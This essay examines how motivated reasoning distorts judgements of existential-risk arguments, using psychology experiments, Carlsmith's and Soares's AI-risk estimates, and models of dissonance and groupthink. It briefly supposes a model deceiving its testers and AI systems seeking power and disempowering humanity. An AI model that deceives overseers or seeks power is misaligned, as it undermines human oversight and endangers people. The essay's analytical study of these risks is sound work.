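# Motivated reasoning in judging existential-risk arguments, and how to allow for it

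## What motivated reasoning is and why existential risk invites it

In motivated reasoning, a person's wish for some conclusion steers their reasoning towards it, usually without their noticing. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists studies of it on subjects as varied as capital punishment, veganism, climate change and COVID-19. It is a particular problem for arguments about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The people who judge these arguments (evaluators, for short) include reviewers, researchers, forecasters, officials, funders and company employees. Nearly all of them stand to gain or lose something depending on the answer, such as a salary or peace of mind, and these interests can push their estimates of the risk down or up.

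The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines it as a risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future. The word "prematurely" matters because humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that such an end would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to a decision. The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive, for instance under a worldwide tyranny that never falls.

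Bostrom described estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century as fairly typical among those who had looked into it, and added that they rely heavily on subjective judgement. One figure he cites is a median of 19% for extinction before 2100, from an informal poll of mostly academic experts. Another comes from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year to set a discount rate. That comes to about 9.5% over a century. Both numbers are closer to credences, the probabilities people give to claims, than to counted frequencies, so they depend on someone's judgement.

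### Kunda's account

The standard account of how wishes affect belief comes from the social psychologist Ziva Kunda. By the 1970s critics had cast doubt on the older idea that people simply believe what suits them. They argued that every experiment that seemed to show this could be explained without wishes. For example, someone who credits a success to talent may just have had good grounds to expect success. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) replied by proposing that a wish works through ordinary thinking, by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person calls up.

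She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the true answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Accuracy goals generally help. People who expect to justify their judgement to others think harder and fall for several well-known biases less often, but only if they have a better method available and recognise it as better. In some studies, urging people to be accurate changed nothing. Hutmacher and colleagues treat the two goals as separate, so a person can hold both strongly at once, and conscientious evaluators probably usually do.

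Kunda argued that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". Because they want to see themselves as objective, they try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they adopt the conclusion only if they succeed. In one of her examples, heavy coffee drinkers who read that caffeine causes disease still saw which parts of the study were strong, but rated those parts as less strong than other readers did. People who reason this way don't notice that they have searched only part of what they know, and that they might have built an equally respectable case for the opposite view if they had wanted to believe it.

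Kunda conceded that the evidence for this biased search was mostly indirect. Thirty-five years later, researchers still start from her definition and the two goals she described, but Hutmacher and colleagues consider it unresolved which mental processes produce the bias in a given case.

### Neighbouring faults

Motivated reasoning is letting the conclusion you want affect how you examine the evidence. Suppose a panel of experts estimates a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI this century, and someone reviewing its report hopes the estimate is too high. She spends three days on the chapter that raises the estimate, where she finds real flaws, and twenty minutes on the chapter that lowers it. She then sincerely concludes that the panel overstated its case.

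A second reviewer thinks 10% is about right but writes "1%" because his client wants a low number. He is lying, and he knows his real estimate is higher. Lawyers and debaters fall between the two reviewers, because they select evidence on purpose but in a role everyone understands. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, uses them to distinguish deliberate case-building from the unwitting kind, and admits that the line is hard to draw in practice.

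Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring what one already believes, whether or not one wishes it to be true. A third reviewer has thought for years that the risk is around 1%. He would be no richer or happier for being right, yet he looks up the studies he remembers as supporting 1% and reads the report's vaguer passages as further support. Nickerson found good evidence for both this disinterested bias and the motivated kind, and he calls both confirmation bias. A person's belief and wish can also conflict, as when someone believes the risk is 30% but badly wants to be talked out of it.

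A fourth reviewer makes an honest error. She mistakes a yearly probability of 0.1% for the probability over the whole century, and so understates the risk almost a hundredfold. She corrects the mistake when a colleague points it out, and she could as easily have erred in the other direction. Finally, the institute may have sent the report only to people who already write about AI catastrophe, most of whom took up the subject because it alarmed them. Their reviews would then lean towards alarm even if each reviewer were perfectly fair. This is a selection effect, a distortion that comes from which people or arguments reach us.

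The first and third reviewers may look identical on paper. Kunda thought a wish might only determine which question a person asks. Someone who hopes the figure is too high asks "Is this inflated?" and then, as people ordinarily do, looks for instances that fit the question. Since most people also want their existing beliefs to be true, experimenters have had great trouble separating the effects of wishes from those of existing beliefs.

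### Four readers of the same figure

Whether a conclusion is unwelcome depends on what a person would lose by accepting it, so the panel's 10% figure is more unwelcome to some people than to others.

An engineer at an AI company owns shares in it. If she accepts the figure, she has to explain to herself why she keeps building AI, and she has to face the possibility that regulators may accept it too and make rules that could lower the value of her shares. If she rejects it, she loses little, perhaps some respect among her more worried colleagues.

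For a researcher at a charity that works on AI safety, most of these pressures work in the opposite direction. Her salary, many of her friendships and her sense of doing something worthwhile depend on the danger being real, so the conclusion she would find hard to accept is that the panel's estimate was a hundred times too high. Accepting 10% is easier, though she has to live with the thought. But if she has told donors for years that the chance is 50%, even 10% is unwelcome, because she would have to go back to them with a much smaller number.

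The third reader is a critic who made his name as a sceptic. He has argued in columns and talks that such estimates are science fiction expressed in numbers. Accepting 10% would mean publicly retracting that view and writing awkward letters to people he has mocked. Rejecting it does him no harm this year and pleases his readers.

The fourth is a parent who works as a dentist and came across the report in a newspaper. She has no money or reputation at stake, but accepting the figure would disturb her picture of her children's adult lives and leave her with a duty to act without knowing how. She can reject it without consequence, and nobody will ever ask her about it. People with no stake in the field can still have a stake in the answer, so outsiders asked to judge the question may not be disinterested.

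Real evaluators, unlike these four, often feel several pulls at once. The essay *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by a researcher who spent three years working on biases in intelligence analysis before turning to AI, describes motives on both sides within the AI-risk community. Some people would like to look forward to a bright future. Others are attached to a theory or a group, or take pride in being farsighted enough to face doom.

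### Why the subject gives wishes room

These wishes would matter less if the question had a quick, public answer. Hutmacher and colleagues note that motivated reasoning is strongest when the material is ambiguous and that contact with reality limits it. People gain little from believing they are gifted athletes if their first race will show otherwise. Beliefs about existential risk face no such early test. Humanity has survived natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which is some evidence about the next hundred years, but Bostrom stresses that we have no record of surviving the new technological dangers. We also cannot learn from an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be in a position to apply the lesson afterwards.

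Relying on experts is the obvious remedy, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives a good test of when to trust their intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often excellent. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues to what will happen, and the expert has had a real opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. A nurse on a ward for newborns meets both conditions, while someone who forecasts political events decades ahead meets neither. How confident they feel doesn't indicate whose intuition to trust.

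People who evaluate existential risk are in the forecaster's position, or a worse one, though their skill can vary by task. An engineer may be very good at predicting what next month's model will do, since she soon finds out whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein call such patchy skill "fractionated expertise" and regard it as a source of overconfidence, because neither the professional nor her audience can easily see where the skill ends. They were writing about intuition, not wishful thinking, but the feedback that trains an expert would also expose a flattering belief. Where that feedback is missing, correction has to come from argument and from other people.

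A reader's wishes can influence how far she updates on evidence, as a small calculation shows. Her prior is her credence before she takes in a piece of evidence. Suppose it is the panel's 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a laboratory then reports that one of its models deceived its testers. The likelihood ratio is the probability of such a report if a catastrophe is coming, divided by its probability if none is. Nickerson explains that an observation is informative only so far as this ratio differs from 1. To update, the reader multiplies her prior odds by the ratio. If she puts it at 3, her odds become 3 to 9 and her credence rises to 25%. A ratio of 1.5 would give 14%, and a ratio of 6 would give 40%. She has no record of past worlds from which to calculate the ratio, and she could defend any of these values to a colleague. Kunda's limit still applies to her, but it leaves her a wide range of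 credences to choose from.

Long arguments leave even more room for bias. Suppose the panel reached 10% through six steps (that companies will build systems of a certain power, that some of these will pursue aims nobody intended, and so on), giving each step a probability of about 68% if the earlier ones hold. A reader who sets every step ten percentage points higher gets 23%, while one who sets every step ten points lower gets 4%, and neither has to choose an outlandish number for any step. The essay *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* adds that small biases also compound within a single step, through what a person looks up, how she weighs it and what she later remembers.

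Even a solid-looking calculation leaves room for judgement. Bostrom observes that when an analysis yields a very small probability of disaster, the chance that the analysis contains a hidden flaw may easily be larger than that probability. The evaluator still has to judge how likely such a flaw is and how bad things would be if there were one.

Incentives also encourage motivated reasoning. A wrong verdict on extinction harms everyone, but one evaluator's verdict seldom changes the outcome, whereas an evaluator who gives an unpopular verdict faces social disapproval personally. The essay compares this with voting, where a single ballot almost never decides anything but agreeing with the neighbours brings daily benefits. The comparison fits the parent better than it fits an official whose signature could stop a project.

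### Yudkowsky's chapter

The existential-risk literature began to address the evaluator's psychology in earnest with Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter in the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Bostrom had earlier proposed a "good-story bias", a pull towards scenarios that would make a good story. Yudkowsky's chapter reviews the psychological research bias by bias and describes how each could affect someone thinking about the end of the world. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they recall examples, and nobody can recall a human extinction. They find a detailed story more plausible than a vague one, so a reassurance that gives five specific reasons can sound safer than it is, even if the failure of any one reason would be fatal. The chapter also covers hindsight, anchoring on arbitrary numbers, overconfidence,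 the failure of concern to grow with the number of lives at stake, and bystanders' tendency to wait for one another.

People have nothing to gain from most of these mistakes. Yudkowsky discusses motivated reasoning only in part of the section on confirmation bias. There he describes "motivated scepticism", the closer scrutiny that people give to evidence they dislike, and warns that readers who learn a list of fallacies and look for them only in other people's arguments become slower to change their minds. The wish he names explicitly lowers estimates of the risk. Extinction is so unpleasant a prospect that people may look harder for reasons why it will not happen than for reasons why it will. He says much less about why somebody might want the risk to be large.

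The chapter also relied on experiments about other subjects, namely word frequencies, flood insurance, gun control and students' thesis deadlines. Yudkowsky acknowledged that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed.

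## How a wish changes the handling of evidence

Nearly all the experiments on motivated reasoning are also about subjects other than existential risk. Psychologists have watched students judge arguments about gun control, take bogus medical tests and wait for electric shocks. But anyone who evaluates an argument on any subject has to frame a question, choose what to read, test what they read, remember it and decide when to stop. A wish can influence each of these steps, and researchers have some idea of how much for most of them.

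### Framing the question

As Kunda suggested, a wish may only determine which question a person asks. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people who like a claim ask "Can I believe this?" and can nearly always find something in its favour, while people who dislike it ask "Must I believe this?" and can usually find a flaw that lets them answer no.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested this with a card puzzle. In its usual form, which about a fifth of people get right, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The right cards are E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. People tend to pick E and 4, although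 nothing on the back of the 4 could break it.

In the first study, 44 Cornell students filled in a questionnaire about how emotional they were. The experimenter then asked each of them to check a claim that all the more emotional people, or all the less emotional people, in a certain group had died early. Each card now stood for a person, with emotionality on one side and an early or late death on the other. Of the students whose claim implied an early death for people like themselves, 46% chose the right cards, against 10% of those whose claim concerned the other type of person. A second study, with 80 students, used stereotypes instead. Of those who checked an unflattering stereotype about their own group, 52% succeeded, against 16% of everyone else. Students who checked a flattering stereotype about their own group had no such advantage, so familiarity with the group doesn't explain the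 result. The samples are small (the 46% is eleven people out of 24), but the gap is large in both studies.

The students who disliked the rule reasoned better than the others, which is why this kind of bias is hard to catch. An evaluator who looks for flaws in an unwelcome argument is doing what a good reviewer should. Her mistake is scrutinizing the welcome argument less, and nobody will find that mistake by checking her criticisms of the unwelcome one.

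### Choosing what to read

In a typical experiment, people state a view or make a decision and then choose from a list of article titles, usually two that support them and two that don't. In *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (2009), Hart, Albarracín and colleagues pooled 300 such results and found that people preferred supporting material by an average of 0.36 of a standard deviation. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* converts this to about 1.9 supporting items for each opposing one. Albarracín put the result more positively to the University of Illinois News Bureau, saying that people are willing to look at the other side about one time in three.

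The preference was about twice as strong on issues that touched people's values (0.51) as on other issues (0.24). It was also stronger among people who were unsure of their view (0.45) than among confident ones (0.23), as one would expect if they were protecting that view. It disappeared when the articles came from poor sources, presumably because those articles didn't threaten people's beliefs.

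Hart and colleagues found little sign that people read more fairly when a question is important. People whose own outcomes depended on the issue were no more even-handed than others (0.39 against 0.35). Usefulness made a much bigger difference. When opposing articles were more useful for the reader's task, such as preparing for a debate, the preference for agreeing articles reversed to −0.39. So an evaluator who has to answer her critics next week may read them more carefully than one who only believes that humanity's future is at stake.

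Most participants in these studies were students in laboratories. A working expert has usually seen the main papers on both sides, so her selection is more in which arguments she takes seriously enough to think about at length. Most of these studies also start from what people already believe, which may differ from what they want to be true. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* comes closer to separating the two. People tended to choose reassuring information when researchers suggested that their health was at risk, perhaps even when it contradicted their own opinion. The researchers regard that conclusion as tentative.

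### Testing the arguments

People also examine arguments unequally. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) asked political science students to rate four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action. They ran the study twice, with 126 and 136 students. They told the students to set their feelings aside and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to others, which should have made the students try harder to be accurate.

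The students still rated arguments on their own side as stronger. A computer secretly timed them, and those with strong opinions or good political knowledge spent 25–50% longer on opposing arguments, or about four to seven seconds more. In the second study, Taber and Lodge also had students list their thoughts about four of the arguments. They wrote an average of 2.5 comments per argument. They commented far more on opposing arguments than on friendly ones, and nearly all of their comments on opposing arguments were attacks.

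In another part of the experiment, students could open eight of sixteen arguments on a screen that named the organisation behind each. The most knowledgeable third chose 70–75% of their arguments from groups they agreed with. These students had more knowledge to draw on for objections, and they used it mainly against the other side. The least knowledgeable students, and those who cared little about the issue, showed much less bias or none.

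These students already had opinions, so it's hard to separate what they wanted to be true from what they believed. Debating competitions avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele surveyed experienced debaters at international competitions. Debaters came to believe facts that favoured their assigned side and became more confident that it was right. The effect was smaller than in laboratory versions of the experiment, but it remained after they had listened to the other side's arguments for an hour. On average, the debaters had no previous attachment to their side, so having to argue for it must have produced the difference. People who represent an organisation's view of AI risk have to argue for it for much longer than a single debate.

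### Remembering and stopping

The evidence on memory is weaker. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Seth Herd reviews studies with effects ranging from about 10% better recall of agreeable arguments to none at all, and in some, people remembered the disagreeable ones better. He suspects that people may remember the most irritating arguments against their view instead of the best ones. If so, someone who goes over the debate in her head would keep rebutting a weak version of her opponents' case.

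The evidence is clearer on when people stop looking. *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, reports three experiments on this. In one, they gave people information about a student's intelligence one card at a time, most of it damning. According to the psychologist Dan Gilbert, in a passage on Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say, while people who disliked him turned over a few and stopped.

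In the other two experiments, people tested their saliva for a made-up enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Some had learned that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who thought they had the deficiency waited longer before they accepted that the test was finished, and they were more likely to test again. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more recent events in their lives that might have distorted the result.

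In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky points out that gathering evidence takes time and money, so people always have to decide when they have enough. Someone buying a house, for example, looks at a few and at some point chooses. There is nothing wrong with stopping, but a person can stop because the answer is pleasant, or call for more research because it isn't. Yudkowsky calls these motivated stopping and motivated continuation.

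Suppose a reader plans to read up to ten articles on AI risk, each equally likely to favour or oppose the conclusion she wants, and judges each one fairly. If she stops as soon as the favourable articles outnumber the unfavourable ones, she will finish with the conclusion she wants about 75% of the time. In those cases the favourable articles will be ahead by only one, while in the rest they will be behind by about three on average. If she kept an exact score over many such searches, it would average out to zero. But people tend to remember the conclusion but not the score. Herd makes a similar point: once we have put a subject aside, we remember what we concluded better than the reasoning that led us there.

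### Threats and payments

If people believe pleasant things because they lose nothing by it, paying them to be right should make them more accurate. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) tested this in five experiments with 1,714 people.

In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for about a seventh of a second and had to say whether it tilted left or right. One direction meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later. Their answers had no influence on the shock, so they had nothing to gain by misreporting what they saw. They were right 72.3% of the time when the tilt was the safe one and 68.6% when it signalled a possible shock. For the hardest patterns, the gap was about eight percentage points.

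Engelmann and colleagues then replaced the shocks with losses of money and ran the experiments online. The gap was 17 percentage points with the same kind of pattern, about four points when people combined eight patterns, and over eight points when they judged whether a screen showed more red or blue dots. Larger losses made people more anxious but did not clearly widen the gap. When the researchers described the same sums as gains, the wishful thinking disappeared.

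In the first three experiments, bigger payments for correct answers made people neither more accurate nor less wishful, even when the reward was up to 200 times larger. People did take longer and reported concentrating harder. In the dot task, they had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots, so effort could make the evidence clearer. Higher payments reduced wishful thinking there, specifically among people who put in more effort and became more accurate.

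That may also explain some of the disagreement between other studies. Schwardmann and his colleagues raised their accuracy payments tenfold, and the debaters stayed just as biased. But in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023), Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues paid Americans for judging correctly whether political headlines were true, and this cut partisan bias by about 30%. Across four experiments with 3,364 people, participants mainly became more likely to accept true news that suited the other party. They may well have suspected it was true and needed a reason to admit it.

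Questions about existential risk vary in the same way. Someone checking how often a model deceived its testers can count the cases, and a reward for accuracy may well make her count more carefully. If she is judging whether a civilisation could recover from losing control of its machines, she has much less to count, and more effort may just produce a longer defence of the answer she prefers.

### Findings that did not hold up

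Later research has weakened some of the best-known claims in this field. For a while researchers worried about a general "backfire effect", in which evidence against a belief makes people hold it more strongly. Herd describes the effect as real but rare. Researchers found it on the question of whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but later researchers could not reproduce it even on fairly similar questions.

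The evidence for polarisation, where people on both sides become more extreme after reading the same balanced material, is also weaker than its reputation suggests. The study usually cited for it, by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper in 1979, relied on participants' own reports of how their views had changed. Taber and Lodge acknowledge that many attempts had failed to find it when they measured attitudes before and after. They found it themselves, but only among students who were knowledgeable, opinionated or especially biased in how they handled the arguments.

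It is also doubtful that knowledge generally makes people more biased, although it seemed to in their experiment. According to Herd, other prominent findings of this kind have not replicated. He adds that knowledge and intelligence don't usually reduce bias either, so an expert can't assume she is less biased than a beginner.

Experiments on hopes of winning money have also given mixed results. Engelmann and colleagues list one study that found wishful thinking, a later replication that found pessimism, a study that found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and another that found no sign of it. They think fear may be a stronger influence than hope, which would explain why their own results were more consistent.

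The finding that people go easier on arguments they like has still replicated many times. The failed replications are somewhat reassuring for an evaluator, since they suggest that reading an unwelcome argument will rarely make her more stubborn.

### How small shadings add up

Most of these effects are modest. Herd estimates that people usually rate agreeable and disagreeable evidence about 8–16% differently. But small effects in the same direction add up over a long argument, as they did in the panel's six steps.

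A consultant who worked for a medical-device startup in the 1990s later described how this happens in a comment on a blog post about conflicts of interest. The people at the startup were honest and put no pressure on the consultant, whose contract allowed publication without their approval. But they paid well and provided good dinners and trips to nice places. The resulting paper estimated whether the device was worth its cost. When the consultant reread it about ten years after the work ended, "at virtually every decision point" the choice had gone slightly in favour of the device, and the case presented as standard was closer to the best case.

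The peer reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable by itself. The consultant had missed it too, and had felt objective at the time. This is only one person's recollection, but it shows why a reviewer who checks a report line by line may find nothing wrong with it.

We can try this on real numbers from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He breaks the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplied together, the probabilities come to about 5%. The table shows how that result changes if a reader raises or lowers each of the first five by a tenth. The last premise is already at 95%, so it is left unchanged.

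| Premise | Carlsmith | A tenth higher | A tenth lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that plan strategically and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 88% | 72% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 44% | 36% |
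| Some of these systems do seek power, and cause great damage | 65% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| This goes on until humanity has lost nearly all its power | 40% | 44% | 36% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six together** | **5.1%** | **8.3%** | **3.0%** |

The higher result is nearly three times the lower one. Five random errors of a tenth, some up and some down, would partly cancel and usually leave a reader's estimate between 4% and 6.5%. She reaches 8.3% or 3.0% only if all five errors go the same way, which a wish can cause.

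Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to about 10%. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by about a seventh would have the same effect, which shows how little the individual numbers have to change for the total to double. The revision doesn't suggest that he was biased before or after it.

### Conditions for disaster and conditions for success

The result also depends on whether the steps lead to disaster or to avoiding it. Carlsmith lists things that must all happen for a disaster to occur. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, instead lists things that must all go right to avoid one. The state of the world has to allow people to use AI for good, researchers have to solve the technical problem of making AI do what its builders intend,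 and the organisations that build it have to be run well enough to use it for good. He thinks each of these is unlikely and puts the chance of disaster above 90%.

Many people would consider it cautious to slightly lower any probability they are given. Taking a tenth off each probability on Carlsmith's list lowers the risk from 5% to 3%. Soares gives no probabilities for his three conditions for avoiding disaster, but suppose, for illustration, that each has a 46% chance if the others hold. The chance of disaster is then about 90%, and taking a tenth off each condition raises it to 93%. The same scepticism can therefore make a reader calmer or more frightened, depending on which list they started with.

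A person's wishes can therefore affect her answer before she assigns any numbers, by making one of the lists seem the natural way to frame the question. Herd could make both approaches agree with his own overall estimate, but only with effort. If he simply accepted either one, it pulled him strongly towards its end of the range. He doesn't think Carlsmith or Soares is trapped in one approach, and he found no experiment similar enough to show how much the choice of approach affects experts. The two men may also just disagree about the facts, in which case rearranging the steps wouldn't make them agree.

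### An attempt to total the bias

Herd has tried to estimate the combined effect of these biases. He expresses each bias as a number that multiplies the odds a person gives to a claim, as a likelihood ratio would for real evidence. He counts each stage twice, once for the person's own bias and once for the bias of the people she listens to. The table gives both numbers for each stage, the person's own first.

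| Stage | Very careful thinker | Careful about what to read | Typical thinker | Motivated, in an echo chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 1.05, 1.05 | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.9, 2 | 2.5, 4 |
| Evaluating it | 1.06, 1.06 | 1.12, 1.12 | 1.12, 1.12 | 1.4, 1.4 |
| Remembering it | 1.02, 1.02 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.2, 1.2 |
| All eight multiplied | 1.55 | 2.86 | 9.01 | 63.5 |
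| Reduced, since biases don't always agree | 1.39 | 2.30 | 6.60 | 44.7 |
| **A correct 50% becomes** | **58%** | **69%** | **86%** | **97%** |

Herd warns repeatedly that these figures are very rough and invites readers to replace them with their own. He calls the framing numbers a "pure wild guess". The social numbers mostly repeat the personal ones, because he had too little evidence to do better. Only the person's own selection, evaluation and memory have much research behind them. If we keep just those three and reduce the total as he does, the typical thinker ends up at 66% instead of 86%, and the person who is careful about her reading at 56% instead of 69%.

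The best-supported number, the 1.9 for selecting evidence, comes from the research that Hart and colleagues pooled. It measures how often people choose agreeable articles, not how far those articles shift their beliefs. Suppose a reader chooses four articles on her side and two against. If each article should change her odds by only 5%, the two extra ones take her from 50% to about 52%. If each should change her odds by 20%, she gets to 59%, and if each should double or halve them, to 80%. The same lopsided reading list can therefore be nearly harmless or very harmful, though a reader who remembers that she chose it can make some allowance for the imbalance.

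This matters a great deal for the table, because the second and third columns differ only in how people select evidence, and that accounts for the whole jump from 69% to 86%. The 1.12 for evaluation has a similar weakness, since rating an article 12% higher is not the same as letting it change your odds by 12%.

Herd says he stands by the more general claim that biases compound in complex reasoning, and the arithmetic of Carlsmith's premises supports that claim without any of these guesses. The two calculations give similar results if we leave out the more extreme columns. For someone who reads widely but otherwise takes no special care, Herd's factor of 2.30 would turn a correct estimate of 5% into about 11% if she wanted the risk to be high, or about 2% if she wanted it to be low.

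## Why an evaluator may want the risk to be small

An engineer who works at an AI company and owns shares in it would lose her peace of mind about working there if she believed in the danger. People usually suspect a financial motive first, but her private opinion doesn't move the share price. If the price fell, she would lose the same amount whatever she believed, and she could sell her shares and go on worrying.

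An evaluator who sold her shares would still have other motives. Someone who has spent ten years building something takes pride in it and finds it hard to hear that the world would be better off without it, and she may feel this just as strongly after she retires. Dread affects even people with no connection to the field. The volunteers who feared an electric shock tended to see the pattern that meant safety, although seeing it did nothing to protect them. A less dramatic motive is the wish for a normal life. People save for a pension, have children and start doctorates on the assumption that the next few decades will resemble the last few. Someone who accepts a 30% chance of catastrophe has to change those plans or carry on with them while only half believing in them.

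Fear of looking foolish also pushes estimates down. Colleagues may tease an evaluator for the rest of her career if she warns of a catastrophe that doesn't come, but no one would be alive to criticize her if she dismissed one that killed everyone.

A person may also doubt a danger because she dislikes what people propose to do about it. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay described one of two remedies for global warming to Americans, then asked whether they accepted a forecast of warming. Among Republicans, 22% accepted it when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market technology. Supporters of gun control showed a similar bias, playing down violent burglaries after reading that strict gun laws leave householders unable to defend themselves. One proposed remedy for AI risk is a halt to training new models, and someone who would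 hate that has a motive to find the case for the risk weak.

### Workers who come to believe the job is safe

*The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*, by George Akerlof and William Dickens (1982), models how people can reach a comforting belief without anyone else deceiving them. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their actions don't fit their beliefs. In the model, workers knowingly take a dangerous job because it pays better. Once they start, it bothers them that they may have chosen badly, so they persuade themselves that the job is safe. They then decline to buy safety equipment because they no longer think they need it.

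Yang (2025), in *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, gives the example of a chemical plant worker who handles a substance that is equally likely to be harmless or poisonous. The job is worth 2 units of satisfaction to him if the substance is harmless and −4 if it is poisonous, so −1 on average. During a slump his only alternative is worth −4, so he takes the job. When the economy recovers, the alternative is worth 0, and he ought to leave, as he would have wanted to when he started. But if fear has led him to lower his estimate of the chance of poison from a half to less than a third, without any new information about the chemical, the job now seems worth more than 0 and he stays.

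An engineer who joined an AI company with misgivings could change her mind in the same way. She might then stop asking for slower releases or more testing, just as the workers stop buying safety equipment. Her mistake could harm people who never chose the job, whereas the plant worker bears most of the harm from his.

The model's awkward assumption is that people choose their beliefs and foresee what those beliefs will lead them to do. Dickens (1986) conceded that this sounds odd for an unconscious reaction in *Crime and Punishment Again*, which applies the same idea to crime. The main effect there remained even when people could not help deceiving themselves.

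He also described an experiment in which researchers forbade children to play with an attractive toy, threatening some with severe punishment and others with mild punishment. Weeks later, with the threat gone, the severely threatened children were more likely to play with it. The mildly threatened children had apparently needed to convince themselves that the toy wasn't much good, since a mild threat was a poor reason for leaving it alone. By the same logic, an employee who admits she is there for the money can go on believing that the danger is real, because the money already explains why she does the job. A colleague who took the job for the good it would do has more need to believe that it does good. The size of someone's shareholding may therefore be a poor guide to how far her beliefs have shifted.

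Evidence from workplaces supports the model only loosely. Viscusi's *Job Safety* estimates that American workers get about $245 billion a year (in 2004 dollars) in extra pay for risking injury, or 5% of all wages, so they clearly notice danger when they bargain over pay. This is consistent with Akerlof and Dickens's model, in which workers see the danger clearly until they start the job. The studies reviewed in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) are harder to reconcile with the model. Construction workers and railway shunters underestimated the risks of their routine tasks, but overestimated those of tasks that they rarely did or that had a dangerous reputation. They had just as much reason to want the frightening tasks to be safe, so familiarity explains the pattern better than wishful thinking does. Familiarity may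 also lead people who work with AI models every day to underestimate the risk.

Akerlof and Dickens concluded that the government should legislate for safety, since workers would not protect themselves. *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), from the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market campaign group, makes the obvious reply that legislators and officials rationalise their choices too.

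### When denial spreads

The plant worker deceives himself on his own, but denial can also spread through a group. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, modelled how this can happen when all the members receive the same bad news about a joint project. Each member can accept the news and stop, or explain it away and carry on. If she explains it away, she keeps her hopes for a while longer but wastes more effort on a bad project.

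Whether she accepts the bad news depends on what her colleagues do. If they carry on regardless and their work makes the outcome worse, accepting the news also means accepting that they are adding to the damage and that she can't stop them. This makes the news grimmer and gives her more reason to avoid it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". The effect reverses in a group whose optimism does good, such as a sports team that keeps trying when it is losing, because the others' efforts make the bad news easier to bear. This differs from following the herd because people in the model don't learn from each other.

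Denial can only sustain itself in this way if the others do enough damage. Bénabou's condition, in slightly simplified notation, is:

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − α)(−L)

Here q is the probability, before the news, that the project is good. H is its value if it is good, and L is its value if it is bad, a negative number. The share of each member's outcome that depends on her own actions is α, and the rest depends on everyone else's. Suppose q is 90%, H is 1 and α is 10%. If L is −0.1, the left side is 0.11 and the right side is 0.09, so the condition fails. If L is −5, the two sides are 0.6 and 4.5, so the condition holds. The same group could then respond to the same news with every member accepting it or every member denying it, provided that hope matters enough to them to make denial tempting, but not so much that they would deny the news even if the others accepted it.

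A shared catastrophe seems to meet this condition. The loss is enormous, nobody can leave, and very little of anyone's fate depends on her own actions. As the loss grows, the condition reduces to q > α, meaning that a person's initial probability of a good outcome is higher than the share of her fate that she controls. This is true of almost everybody except convinced pessimists. Bénabou mentions global warming as a problem people might deny in this way. He also shows that when people's fates are closely tied, worse news can push a realistic group into denial.

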